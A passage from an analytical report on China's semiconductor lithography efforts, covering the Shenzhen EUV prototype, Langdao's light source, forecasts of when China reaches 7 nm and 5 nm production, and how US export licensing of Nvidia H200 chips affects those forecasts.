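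No outside source has published the machine's speed or running time. JP Morgan's analysts made the same point the day after The Information's report, and added that yield and overlay (how accurately each layer lines up with the one below) also matter. Overlay is particularly important for SMIC because SMIC relies so much on multipatterning. The Financial Times reported that a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of adjustments, so the first five are unlikely to do much production work before the second half of 2027. In *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*, van Gerven (2025) expected the step from prototype to high-yield production to take years.

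The sourcing for these reports is thin but fairly consistent. According to Ma (2025), in *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit*, the Financial Times relied on two anonymous people. The Information's sources would not identify the manufacturer, but one Reuters source did. Reuters also found corporate records showing that two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The records are good evidence that the company is well funded and has the right connections, but they contain no information about the machine. Three news organisations have described what seems to be the same programme at successive stages, so the machine very probably exists, unless they all relied on the same misinformed sources.

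There is less reason to assume that the machine works well enough for production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, recalls the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese ArF machine, which uses 193 nm light, but has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

### How an EUV machine works

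Because an EUV machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and water, China's engineers can reuse only part of what they have learned from DUV. The main steps in an EUV machine are:

1. **Source.** A powerful laser turns droplets of tin into plasma at about 200,000 °C. A curved collector mirror gathers some of the plasma's EUV light into a beam.
2. **Illuminator.** More mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask.
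3. **Mask.** The mask carries the circuit pattern. In an EUV machine it is itself a mirror, with dark areas that absorb the light. A stage moves it back and forth at extreme acceleration.
4. **Projection optics.** A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and focuses it on the wafer.
5. **Wafer stage.** The stage moves the wafer in step with the mask. ASML's checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, to within less than a nanometre.
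6. **Resist.** The light changes the chemistry of a coating on the wafer, the resist. The factory then washes part of the coating away and etches the pattern into the material underneath.

The mirrors are the hardest part to copy, and they absorb most of the source's light. Even a very good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so if the light bounces off ten of them, only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) reaches the wafer. With mirrors that absorb 40%, only 0.6% would reach it, and the machine would need a source nearly five times as powerful to expose wafers at the same speed. A country whose mirrors are worse than ASML's therefore needs a more powerful source than ASML's to match its output.

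ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML's newest generation of machines, High-NA EUV, has a larger numerical aperture than ordinary EUV and so prints finer features. Zeiss says the optical system for these machines has about 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce. Ten of the machines were running at four customers by September 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

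Resist could be a problem even if China's machines worked perfectly. James (2026) notes in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese companies supply almost none of the resist that immersion machines use. EUV machines need a different resist.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The only detailed account of a complete Chinese EUV machine is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished the prototype in early 2025. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machines, which are about as big as a school bus. When that failed, they made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills almost a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

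Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, and some worked under false names, with matching identity cards. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019 and offered each a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

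Many of the parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon in Japan. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each graduate's work, and they get a bonus when they succeed.

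A laboratory can build a prototype from salvaged parts, but a factory making EUV machines every month needs companies that can manufacture each part. The Chinese prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the team has not been able to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun made the machine operational by finding a way to bring EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

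The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, not mass production of AI chips with EUV. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

Two people supplied the central claims about what the machine can do and when it should make chips. Other sources confirmed some details, including the false identities, the Japanese parts and Huawei's role. Reuters also checked government recruitment policies, patent filings and online auctions of old ASML equipment, none of which directly shows that the machine exists. The claim about the Changchun institute came from one person.

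The account is still more believable than most Chinese announcements of breakthroughs. CSIS argues that Chinese companies and local governments exaggerate progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing. That motive is weaker for people leaking details of a classified project, particularly when they call the machine crude and doubt the official deadline, though they could have had other motives, such as persuading Washington that export controls are futile. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters the project was "no doubt" technically feasible and that the question was how long it would take.

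The Financial Times had reported three months earlier that SiCarrier was leading an EUV project, code-named Mount Everest, that was still at an early stage. This may be the same project, since SiCarrier is also based in Shenzhen and linked to Huawei, and a machine that has never made a chip could fairly be called early-stage. It could equally be a second project.

### Langdao Silex's 15-watt source

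In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in Shanghai. The company grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its source uses a laser and tin, on the same principle as ASML's. The company lists an output of more than 15 watts, a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running. Staff at the exhibition said that about 90% of the system was Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away.

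ASML needed a 250-watt source to expose 125 wafers an hour in 2018, and by April 2025 it had demonstrated 1,000 watts, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. If speed falls in proportion to power, ASML's 2018 machine would expose 7 or 8 wafers an hour with a 15-watt source. The real number would be a little higher because the machine spends some of its time moving wafers, which takes no longer with a weak source.

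Even this comparison may overstate Langdao's power, because the company does not state where it measured the 15 watts. Only part of the light from a plasma reaches the beam. *EUV Source Power Reported Up*, written when the industry hoped for commercial EUV by 2009, reports that a German company generated 400 watts and expected to collect 50. If Langdao measured its output at the plasma and lost the same proportion, it would have about 2 usable watts.

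According to the same article, engineers then thought 115 watts would be enough for 120 wafers an hour, but ASML eventually needed more than twice that power for about the same speed.

Western and Japanese companies were at Langdao's level more than a decade ago. *Gigaphoton hits 20W with EUV source* (2013) reported that the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, which was competing with the American company Cymer to supply ASML, had reached a peak of 20 watts. Gigaphoton did not get into mass production despite this result. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, and today's machines use Cymer's source.

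Langdao turns about 1.5% of its laser's power into EUV light, by its own minimum figures. A Shanghai team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, thinks its design could approach 6% (zhangxinyue, 2025). At 6%, a 1,000-watt laser would yield 60 watts, so China would still need a much stronger laser as well as a more efficient plasma. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) lists long-term stability as the other major challenge. Chip factories run all year, so a light source must stay stable for much longer than a hundred hours.

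Reuters gave no figure for the power of the light source in the Shenzhen prototype, and there is no sign that the prototype uses Langdao's source. Langdao describes its product as low-power. Such sources can be useful for inspecting masks and wafers, and Ahn compared Langdao's to those of Esol, a South Korean company that makes them for inspection and has also printed a pattern with one. So 15 watts should not be taken as the limit of what China can do. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that such publicity helps state-backed projects attract money.

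### Particle accelerators and other light sources

Chinese researchers are also studying ways to make EUV light without firing a laser at tin. The most ambitious uses a particle accelerator, in which electrons travel round a large ring at nearly the speed of light and give off radiation whenever magnets bend their path. With the right magnets, some of that radiation is EUV. One ring could in principle supply a factory full of lithography machines, and there would be no tin to dirty the mirrors.

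A claim circulated in 2025 that Beijing was building such a ring, the High Energy Photon Source, with 1,000 times the power of one ASML High-NA machine. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* answered that these rings are very useful for research but impractical for manufacturing. One difficulty is that every machine would stop whenever the ring did. A ring would also solve only the problem of power, and China would still need the mirrors, masks and stages that it finds so hard to make.

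Discharge sources make the plasma with an electric current. TechInsights agrees that for some purposes, such as inspection, they are simpler, smaller and cheaper than ASML's type, but doubts that they would keep this advantage at the power lithography needs. A third method fires very short laser pulses into a gas. The Chinese company Lumiverse has built such a source, which a commenter on SemiWiki thinks is probably also for inspection. A Lumiverse spokesman said China could not yet make the collector mirrors that a tin source requires. Lumiverse is selling an alternative, so it has a reason to say this, but the claim fits Reuters' account of the optics.

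### From a light source to mass production

News reports often use "breakthrough" for any of five quite different stages:

| Stage | What has to work | Chinese machines at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | steady light at a useful power | Langdao Silex's EUV source, still at low power |
| Prototype | source, mirrors, mask and stages together | the Shenzhen EUV machine |
| First working chip | dozens of layers, all aligned | no EUV machine yet |
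| Pilot line | tests on real wafers in a chip factory | Aishengna's immersion machine |
| High-volume production | fast, reliable work with good yields, all year | SMEE's older DUV and i-line machines, in small numbers |

Each stage from a first chip to high-volume production tests something the previous one does not. The Shenzhen machine could make its first chip even if it processed only one wafer a day and engineers had to realign it by hand between exposures. A pilot line would expose faults that appear only after weeks of running, such as tin building up on the mirrors. For high-volume production, the manufacturer also has to build many machines that perform alike and keep spare parts and technicians near every customer.

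By this measure, China is two stages further along in immersion DUV than in EUV, so of the two programmes, only immersion DUV could affect how many AI chips China makes in the 2020s. Langdao's estimate of three to five years is for mass production of the light source alone, and a complete machine would take longer.

### Etching, deposition and other tools

China is much stronger in chipmaking tools other than lithography machines. SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have replaced many foreign machines for etching, measurement, polishing and depositing thin films of material. Nikkei Asia found that the combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers had grown by 473% since 2019. The largest, Naura, ranks sixth in the world. Meghan Harris, an official in the first Trump administration, said China already had competitors to Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, three of the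 world's leading toolmakers.

James reports that China's etching and deposition companies now outsell KLA, an American toolmaker. KLA specialises in inspection and measurement, which makes the comparison less impressive.

China's strength in deposition and etching tools partly makes up for its weakness in lithography. Quadruple patterning uses deposition and etching to multiply the printed lines, so as SMIC uses more of it, SMIC can do more of its work on machines that China makes well.

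SMIC and CXMT have both lost a significant share of their yield by switching to Chinese tools, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, but have kept using them. The two chipmakers also give Chinese toolmakers the settings and data from their foreign machines so that the toolmakers can tune their own. An engineer at Naura described this as routine. Aishengna could benefit in the same way, since its first customers already run ASML's immersion machines and can compare the results wafer by wafer.

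## Forecasts of lithography from ASML's history, expert surveys and banks

Forecasts of when China will have its own advanced lithography machines range from 2027 to the 2040s. They differ partly because forecasters date different stages of development, and a machine can work in a laboratory ten years before chip factories use it in large numbers. In June 2026, Low, Turner and Dean published a forecast for AI Futures Project and The Substrate that has unusually clear milestones. They argue that forecasters should take the mid-2030s as their starting estimate for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

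### Two milestones and two methods

The first milestone is large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. The second is large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or better. A prototype that prints a few working chips would not meet either milestone.

AI Futures Project estimates both dates from the history of ASML and its customers. The industry method starts from the year China began work on a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry took to go from first work on it to selling chips made with it. The product method finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best one and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there.

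| Milestone and method | History outside China | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's machine, 2025 | 2033 |
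| DUV, product, late | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's machine, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | first EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | the same | 23 | start of serious Chinese work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
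| EUV, product, late | ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

KrF machines are an older type of DUV machine that uses light with a longer wavelength, 248 nm. The midpoint of each range serves as the median. For DUV, the medians are 2035 by the industry method and between 2034 and 2035 by the product method. For EUV, they are 2041 and 2038, respectively.

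The product method comes down to a short sum:

date in China = date ASML or its customers got there + China's lag

AI Futures Project compares the Yuliangsheng machine that SMIC was testing in 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007, a lag of 18 years. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, in 2015, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips in 2018. Adding 18 years to each date gives 2033 for a comparable Chinese machine and 2036 for sales of 7 nm chips made with it. These dates assume that China will advance at ASML's past pace, keeping the lag at 18 years.

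### The choice of starting year

The EUV result depends on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype resembles. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, van Gerven (December 2025) considered even the word "prototype" rather generous for a factory-sized machine that had produced only EUV light. Reuters dates ASML's first working EUV prototype to 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is comparable to that one, China's lag is 24 years and the product method gives 2044 instead of 2037 to 2039.

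The industry method is even more sensitive to the choice of interval and starting point. Adding the shorter DUV interval, 27 years, to the year SMEE was founded gives 2029, while adding the longer one to the year of its first KrF machine gives 2041. Another possible starting point is the first immersion machine. ASML shipped its first in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips, so if a Chinese immersion machine reached a factory in 2025, the same interval would put Chinese 7 nm production in 2039.

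The method also counts an early Chinese effort that achieved little. SMEE set out in 2002 to build a DUV machine under a state research programme, which failed. Yuliangsheng, whose machine SMIC tested, probably dates only from 2022. Thirty years from then would be 2052, which seems implausible for a company that had an immersion machine in a chip factory within about three years. Yuliangsheng moved this fast because it began with imported parts, experienced engineers and decades of published research. The product method is better because it starts from what China's machines can do now.

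### A sample of one company

Both methods rely almost entirely on ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon also makes immersion machines, but AI Futures Project leaves it out of the product comparison because ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market.

ASML's history is a single case, so it doesn't show how much the time varies between attempts, and it is a case of success. Nikon and Canon fell behind ASML in EUV and never brought a commercial machine to market. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's forecast similarly objected that the latest possible date should be "never". 2038 and 2044 are therefore not true upper limits.

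Another weakness makes the DUV forecast too late. ASML had a suitable machine in 2015, and the three years to 2018 were largely the time TSMC took to develop and launch a 7 nm process. SMIC has made 7 nm chips on imported ASML machines for years, so it would have to adapt its existing process to a Chinese machine but not develop a new process. The early end of the product range, 2033, is therefore more convincing than the late end.

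### Reasons China could move faster

Chinese engineers can save time by skipping approaches to EUV that ASML tried and abandoned, such as using xenon in the light source instead of tin droplets. The product method starts from a machine that already generates EUV light, so China had made much of this saving by 2025. A forecaster who subtracts several more years for it risks counting it twice.

Former ASML staff can also bring knowledge that isn't in any patent. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed seven semiconductor experts about the inputs China needed to build chipmaking tools. They rated people with technical know-how as the most important bottleneck, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined. Espionage is another source of knowledge. AI Futures Project says China has hacked ASML and related institutions several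 times, and expects ASML to be outmatched if the Chinese state commits fully.

Money constrains China less than it did ASML, whose suppliers each needed a business case for investing in EUV. The third phase of China's main state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. Demand is also larger. ASML initially sold tens of EUV machines a year, mostly for making phone chips, whereas Chinese companies could want more than 100 a year to catch up in AI.

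More engineers would help, but probably less than proportionally. Another AI Futures Project reader suggested that the speed of progress might grow with the square root of the number of engineers. By that rule, China would need four times ASML's workforce to cut the 12 years to EUV to six. No evidence supports the rule, but it illustrates how large an effort China would need to reach the EUV milestone by 2031.

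A different way of generating EUV light could make ASML's history a poor guide. Tsinghua University is working on steady-state microbunching, a particle-accelerator method in which tightly bunched electrons radiate more strongly. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiong'an, south of Beijing. AI Futures Project is very sceptical of it.

### AI as an accelerator of toolmaking

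ASML developed its EUV machines without modern AI. AI Futures Project points out that an EUV machine needs millions of lines of code, which coding agents such as Claude Code can already help write. Software also runs the measurements and corrects the mask patterns for printing distortions. Later AI systems could simulate a mirror or a plasma well enough to replace some experiments. They could also choose better experiments, run automated laboratories and help a manufacturer move from building one machine to building a hundred.

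How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose the EUV milestone would otherwise arrive in 2037, ten years after the start of 2027. If programming, design and simulation make up a third of those ten years, and AI does them ten times as fast, the work takes seven years and the milestone arrives in 2034. If those tasks make up a tenth, it arrives less than a year early.

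The rest of the work is physical. Technicians have to polish mirrors, wait for parts and run wafers for months to find out what breaks. Better AI could also shorten this work by finding the causes of faults sooner, but testing whether a machine runs reliably for a year still takes a year. AI would save the most time if it designed machines that needed fewer of these tests.

One reader suggested that export controls could leave Chinese AI models behind American ones and slow any research that relied on them. AI helps ASML too, but that affects only how far ahead ASML is when China reaches a fixed milestone such as 7 nm and doesn't delay the milestone itself. AI Futures Project does not estimate the effect of AI and considers it a large source of uncertainty.

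### Weak suppliers and reluctant factories

ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in their fields, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of universities and state institutes and have little experience of making commercial products. One late part can hold up the whole machine, so quick progress on light sources won't help much if the mirrors are years behind.

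ASML also had excellent customers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it to sustain its EUV work through more than a decade without commercial production. A TSMC director described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as one team. SMIC is much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. SMIC's low yields on advanced chips also make it harder to tell whether a fault comes from a new lithography machine or from another step.

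Chinese factories have good reason to avoid domestic lithography machines as long as they can use ASML's, which give higher yields and more wafers an hour. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a home-grown machine in its factory. James reports, however, that since the end of 2025 chipmakers adding capacity have had to get at least half the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers, and argues that this guarantees customers for the new lithography machines. But a factory could meet the quota with etching, cleaning and deposition machines, which weakens the guarantee. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied only 18% of lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging.

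Losing access to ASML's machines would give China a stronger push to develop its own. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief said that an American bill to further restrict DUV sales to China would speed up that development, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML has a reason to say this, because the bill would reduce its sales. But restrictions also explain why SMIC began testing a Chinese machine.

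### The production reports of July 2026

About five weeks after the AI Futures Project published its forecast, The Information and Reuters reported that Aishengna was producing immersion DUV machines in Shanghai. A reader who took "mass production" literally might conclude that the forecast was wrong by at least six years.

Aishengna's machine can reportedly print 28 nm class features in a single exposure. Making 7 nm chips with it would take multipatterning, and the first five machines were only for testing. ASML's best immersion machines, by comparison, align layers to within 2.5 nm and expose 330 wafers an hour. James adds that many critical parts still come from Japan and that late component deliveries limited the year's output to about five machines.

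AI Futures Project had also allowed for machines like these. It cited Yuliangsheng's target of mass production in 2027 and expected the machines to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which it said shipped in 2009. If the machines delivered in July 2026 are already that good, China's lag is 17 years instead of 18. The product method then gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before.

China could beat that estimate and begin large-scale 7 nm production around 2029 if Aishengna delivers its planned 20 machines in 2027 and they work well after a year or so of adjustment. AI Futures Project does not say how many wafers count as "large-scale", but the roughly 29,000 a month that 20 good machines could support surely would.

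SMEE planned to have a production version of its immersion machine in early 2022, according to CCS Insight's *Chinese Chipmakers Look Inward for Equipment Suppliers*, but chip factories never deployed it. Tom's Hardware expects that even if SMIC gets Yuliangsheng's machine into a 28 nm process by 2027, going below 10 nm will take redesigned machines and several more years. Senior figures in the Chinese industry seem to agree. In an article on national goals, executives and academics suggested stable production at 14 nm and only a trial run of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. AI Futures Project thinks this hints at the goals of the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

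The early 2030s are therefore a better central estimate for 7 nm than the mid-2030s, partly because of the July reports and partly because SMIC already has experience with 7 nm. James suggests watching for production wafers with published speed and yield, and checking whether Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027.

### Estimates of how many years China is behind

Executives and banks often give a lag instead of a date. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that because of the ban on EUV exports China "will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). He gave the same range in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He was estimating how far behind Chinese chipmaking is without EUV, not when China will build an EUV machine.

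Fouquet's range is also high if it refers only to how small SMIC can make its circuits. SMIC's N+3 process, which reached the market in late 2025, is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, and TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, so SMIC is less than ten years behind on density. The range makes more sense if it includes cost and yield, or if it is a forecast of the eventual gap as TSMC advances.

*Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported in September that Zeiss puts China about 15 years behind in EUV. That would place China in 2026 where ASML was in 2011, nine years before TSMC's 5 nm chips. At ASML's pace, China would therefore reach 5 nm chips in 2035, not 15 years from now in 2041.

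UBS compares China to the ASML of 2004. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* attributes the comparison to the bank's analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies. Goldman Sachs has put China's lag at about 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware. The same sum turns each lag into a date:

| Estimate | China's lag | Implied date for 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
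| Zeiss | 15 years | 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, product method | 17–19 years | 2037–2039 |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 years | 2040 |
| UBS | 22 years | 2042 |

UBS forecasts that China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume in two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The DUV forecast probably refers to a 28 nm class machine, with 7 nm production coming later, which would help explain why it looks far more optimistic than AI Futures Project's. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and the NXT:1950i in 2009, so it took about two to five years to get from the stage UBS describes to a successful 28 nm class product.

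The bank bases its view partly on a surge in Chinese patents, particularly for light sources and lasers. Patents show what engineers are working on but not whether the technology is reliable enough for a factory, and lasers are only one of the difficult parts of a lithography machine.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more optimistic in a March 2026 interview. He was sure that China would have fully indigenous DUV machines by 2030 and guessed that it might make around 100 a year, though he called that number a shot in the dark. From the 20 machines planned for 2027, Aishengna would have to raise its output by about 70% a year to reach 100 in 2030.

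Patel expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many. He pointed out that ASML's machines worked to some extent in the early 2010s and that mass production took another five to seven years. Adding that delay to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037, close to AI Futures Project's earliest date. Patel, UBS and AI Futures Project all reason from ASML's history, so their agreement on the late 2030s is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

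### Crowds and expert panels

In 2021, CSET also asked its experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. A company could make machines good enough for China's protected market long before it could win customers from ASML, so the answers are little help in dating either milestone.

In late 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research organisation RAND, asked the public more precise questions. In *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the public gave a 37% chance that before 2026 a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. In *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), it gave a 45% chance of an EUV machine that could process 90 an hour before 2030. Each speed was about half that of ASML's latest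 machine of the same type, and research and demonstration machines did not count.

The DUV deadline passed while SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine, with no sign that the machine had reached the required speed. The 45% forecast for EUV now looks much too high, because even the Shenzhen prototype may not produce its first chip until 2030. RAND did not score the forecasts, so participants had little reason to work hard on them.

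RAND also put the questions to experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panel members give estimates, hear each other's reasons and revise. The experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of RAND's report from May. Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, and one outcome is not enough to show which method is better.

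Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give the earliest dates. In August 2025, their median forecast for *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was November 2027, with a 25% chance that it would happen before mid-September 2025. By June 2026, the median had moved to May 2027. The question requires a "fully functional" EUV machine, but AI Futures Project objects that a single prototype might count. On a loose enough reading, the Shenzhen machine could already come close to qualifying.

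Other Metaculus questions cover harder milestones. In June 2026, users gave an 87% chance of a "yes" before 2033 in Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*. The title doesn't require the EUV machine to be Chinese, so an ASML machine might count if export controls ended. That may be why users in late 2025 thought volume production was more likely (90%) than a Chinese firm putting an EUV machine on the market (80%), in *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), by DerMannOhneEigenschaften. Another explanation is that Huawei might build machines only for its own factories.

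In late 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that a Chinese-made immersion DUV machine would be used in volume production before 2028 (*Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production*, 2023). Production of 28 nm or simpler chips would count.

### The forecasts arranged by milestone

| What has to happen | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV machine processes 140 wafers an hour | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 | 37% before 2026 |
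| A factory uses a Chinese immersion machine in volume production, for any chip | Metaculus, late 2025 | 80% before 2028 |
| China makes immersion machines in high volume | UBS, September 2026 | 2028–2031 |
| China has fully indigenous DUV machines | Patel, March 2026 | by 2030 |
| Factories use Chinese DUV machines for 7 nm chips on a large scale | AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032–2038 |
| China makes a "fully functional" EUV machine | Metaculus, June 2026 | median May 2027 |
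| China has a few working EUV machines | Patel, March 2026 | by 2030 |
| Chinese EUV machine processes 90 wafers an hour | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 | 45% before 2030 |
| A Chinese company markets an EUV machine | Metaculus, June 2026 | 90% before 2033 |
| A Chinese factory uses EUV in volume production | Metaculus, June 2026 | 87% before 2033 |
| China develops EUV machines | UBS, September 2026 | unlikely before 2036 |
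| Factories use Chinese EUV machines for 5 nm chips on a large scale | AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2037–2044 |

Forecasts for DUV differ mostly because they concern different milestones. Metaculus, UBS, Patel and AI Futures Project could all be right if a Chinese machine enters volume production of 28 nm chips in 2027, its maker reaches high volume by 2030, and SMIC uses such machines for most of its 7 nm chips in 2033.

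The EUV forecasts of 2027 and 2037 can both be right, because the first is for one machine and the second is for large-scale production. Differences in wording don't explain why Metaculus users, only 51 of whom had made a forecast, gave volume production before 2033 an 87% chance. Unless they expected China to use imported machines, they disagree with AI Futures Project and UBS by at least four years. Volume production by the end of 2032 would require China to go from a machine that has never made a chip to a working production line in about six years. ASML and its customers took nine years to get from their full prototype of 2010 to the first commercial chips.

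## How foreign chips, tools and cloud services change the forecasts

Until Chinese lithography machines can replace ASML's, Chinese AI companies' computing power will depend partly on what they can still get from abroad. Every forecast assumes something about this, and both Washington and Beijing changed their rules repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The channels raise different quantities:

| Channel | What it raises | Effect on the forecasts |
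|---|---|---|
| Licensed AI chips | stock of computing power in China | lowers the Chinese share of the market |
| Smuggled AI chips | stock of computing power in China | mostly missing from sales figures |
| Computing power rented abroad | what Chinese companies can use, but not the stock in China | lowers recorded demand for chips in China |
| Smuggled and stockpiled memory | output of Chinese AI chips | raises estimates for 2026 in particular |
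| Chipmaking machines, parts and servicing | output of logic and memory | supports the capacity forecasts for SMIC and CXMT |
| Foreign components, and machines to take apart | ability to make tools | brings the lithography dates forward |

### Licensed Nvidia chips

The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Since 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered each application individually instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must show that the total processing power they send will not exceed half of what goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS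 Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

That limit allowed very large sales. McGuire had calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Far fewer H200 chips arrived, mainly because Beijing held them back. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though more buyers had American licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. By then Beijing was granting import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent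 take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At Morgan Stanley's price of $30,000 per chip, that equals about 80,000 H200s, less than 3% of the number in McGuire's scenario. That estimate is consistent with a Reuters report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

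Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of them as sold, or Reuters' count is too high.

If the 600,000 chips exist, their combined computing power equals about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Releasing them would help Chinese AI developers a great deal, but it would also make China look less self-sufficient. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips this year. Adding $18 billion of H200s would reduce the Chinese suppliers' share of the combined total to 54%.

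On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. There was no sign of a restart by early December, so a forecast for 2027 that includes large H200 imports now depends on both Nvidia and Beijing changing their policies.

### Smuggled chips

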